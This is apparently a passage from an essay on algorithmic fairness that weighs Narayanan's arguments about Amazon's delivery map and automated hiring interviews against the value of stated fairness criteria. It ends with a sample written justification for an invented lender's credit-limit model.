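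Narayanan's example is Amazon's free same-day delivery. In 2016 the company chose neighbourhoods for the service with a data-driven system that, it said, considered only cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a qualifying area. Researchers could supply a fairness definition to match almost any view of how far Amazon was responsible for correcting the results of centuries of injustice. Narayanan thinks that this question should be settled through democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections, and that the public will fiercely resist a criterion it rejects, however well a philosopher has defended it.

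Narayanan also argues that the criteria miss harms done by institutions. Some companies screen applicants with automated video interviews. When journalists tested one product, it gave the same video much higher scores after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether it predicts job performance. Even if the software treats every group alike, it demeans people by making their prospects depend on performing for a machine. Employers use such tools mostly for poorly paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer people. A criterion that compares the applicants for one job can't detect this, because the people who never face the software aren't in the data.

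Much of this is right, and he is fair to the other side, crediting researchers and campaigners with pressure that made companies and police forces change or abandon several discriminatory systems. He thinks the cases that went well had a limited technical fault, while the harder ones required better institutions, a right of appeal or a political decision.

The best reply is that democratic politics needs the same reasons. If a legislature debated Amazon's delivery map, its members would want to know how large the disparity was, what it would cost to reduce, and why it did or didn't matter. A fairness criterion can help with that if its premise is stated; it disguises a value judgement when the premise is left out. The resistance Narayanan predicts gives campaigners a good reason to change public opinion, but it doesn't show that the public is right. A majority can be as unjust as a committee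 of engineers, which is why courts protect some rights against majorities.

Politics also leaves much undecided. Colorado's legislators spent two years on their law without saying which disparities in a lender's model are acceptable. The lender still has to decide, so the lender owes the justification.

### What a written justification would contain

Suppose the invented lender uses its flags to cut people's credit limits. Its justification could fit on a page:

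| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the model for? | To decide whose credit limit to cut, so that we lose less money and fewer borrowers take on debt they can't repay |
| What does it predict? | A missed payment within a year. Our records don't distinguish people who couldn't pay from people who forgot |
| How bad is each mistake? | We count a needless cut and an overlooked missed payment as equally bad, so we act on scores above 0.5 |
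| Which criterion do we use, and why? | Calibration within groups A and B, because a borrower's limit should depend on her own estimated risk, and a score should be equally good evidence about everyone |
| Who does worse as a result? | Reliable payers in group A. We cut the limits of 40% of them, compared with 10% in group B |
| What did we reject? | Equal false positive rates. With our present scores, this would spare 150 reliable payers in group A but overlook 225 more people there who will miss a payment |
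| What can a borrower do about a mistake? | Send us payslips or rent receipts. An employee with the power to restore the limit will reply within a week |
| Who decided, and when? | The credit committee, before anyone tested the model. Later changes appear below, with reasons |
| What would change our minds? | Evidence that cuts do more harm than we assumed, or a model of similar accuracy with a smaller gap |

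The lender's page of answers would be of little use if nobody outside the lender could reject it. This is why Binns's definition of accountability includes a sanction, which a regulator or a court would have to impose. The lender would also need to support its answers with evidence, such as the test results and the committee's minutes.

After reading this, a reliable payer in group A might still think the lender is wrong, but she could now say which judgement she disputes. She might argue that a needless cut is twice as bad as an overlooked missed payment, because it could stop her repairing the car she drives to work. The threshold for cutting a limit would then be two thirds. Nobody in either group has a score that high, so the lender would have to leave everyone's limit unchanged or explain why she is mistaken about the harm.
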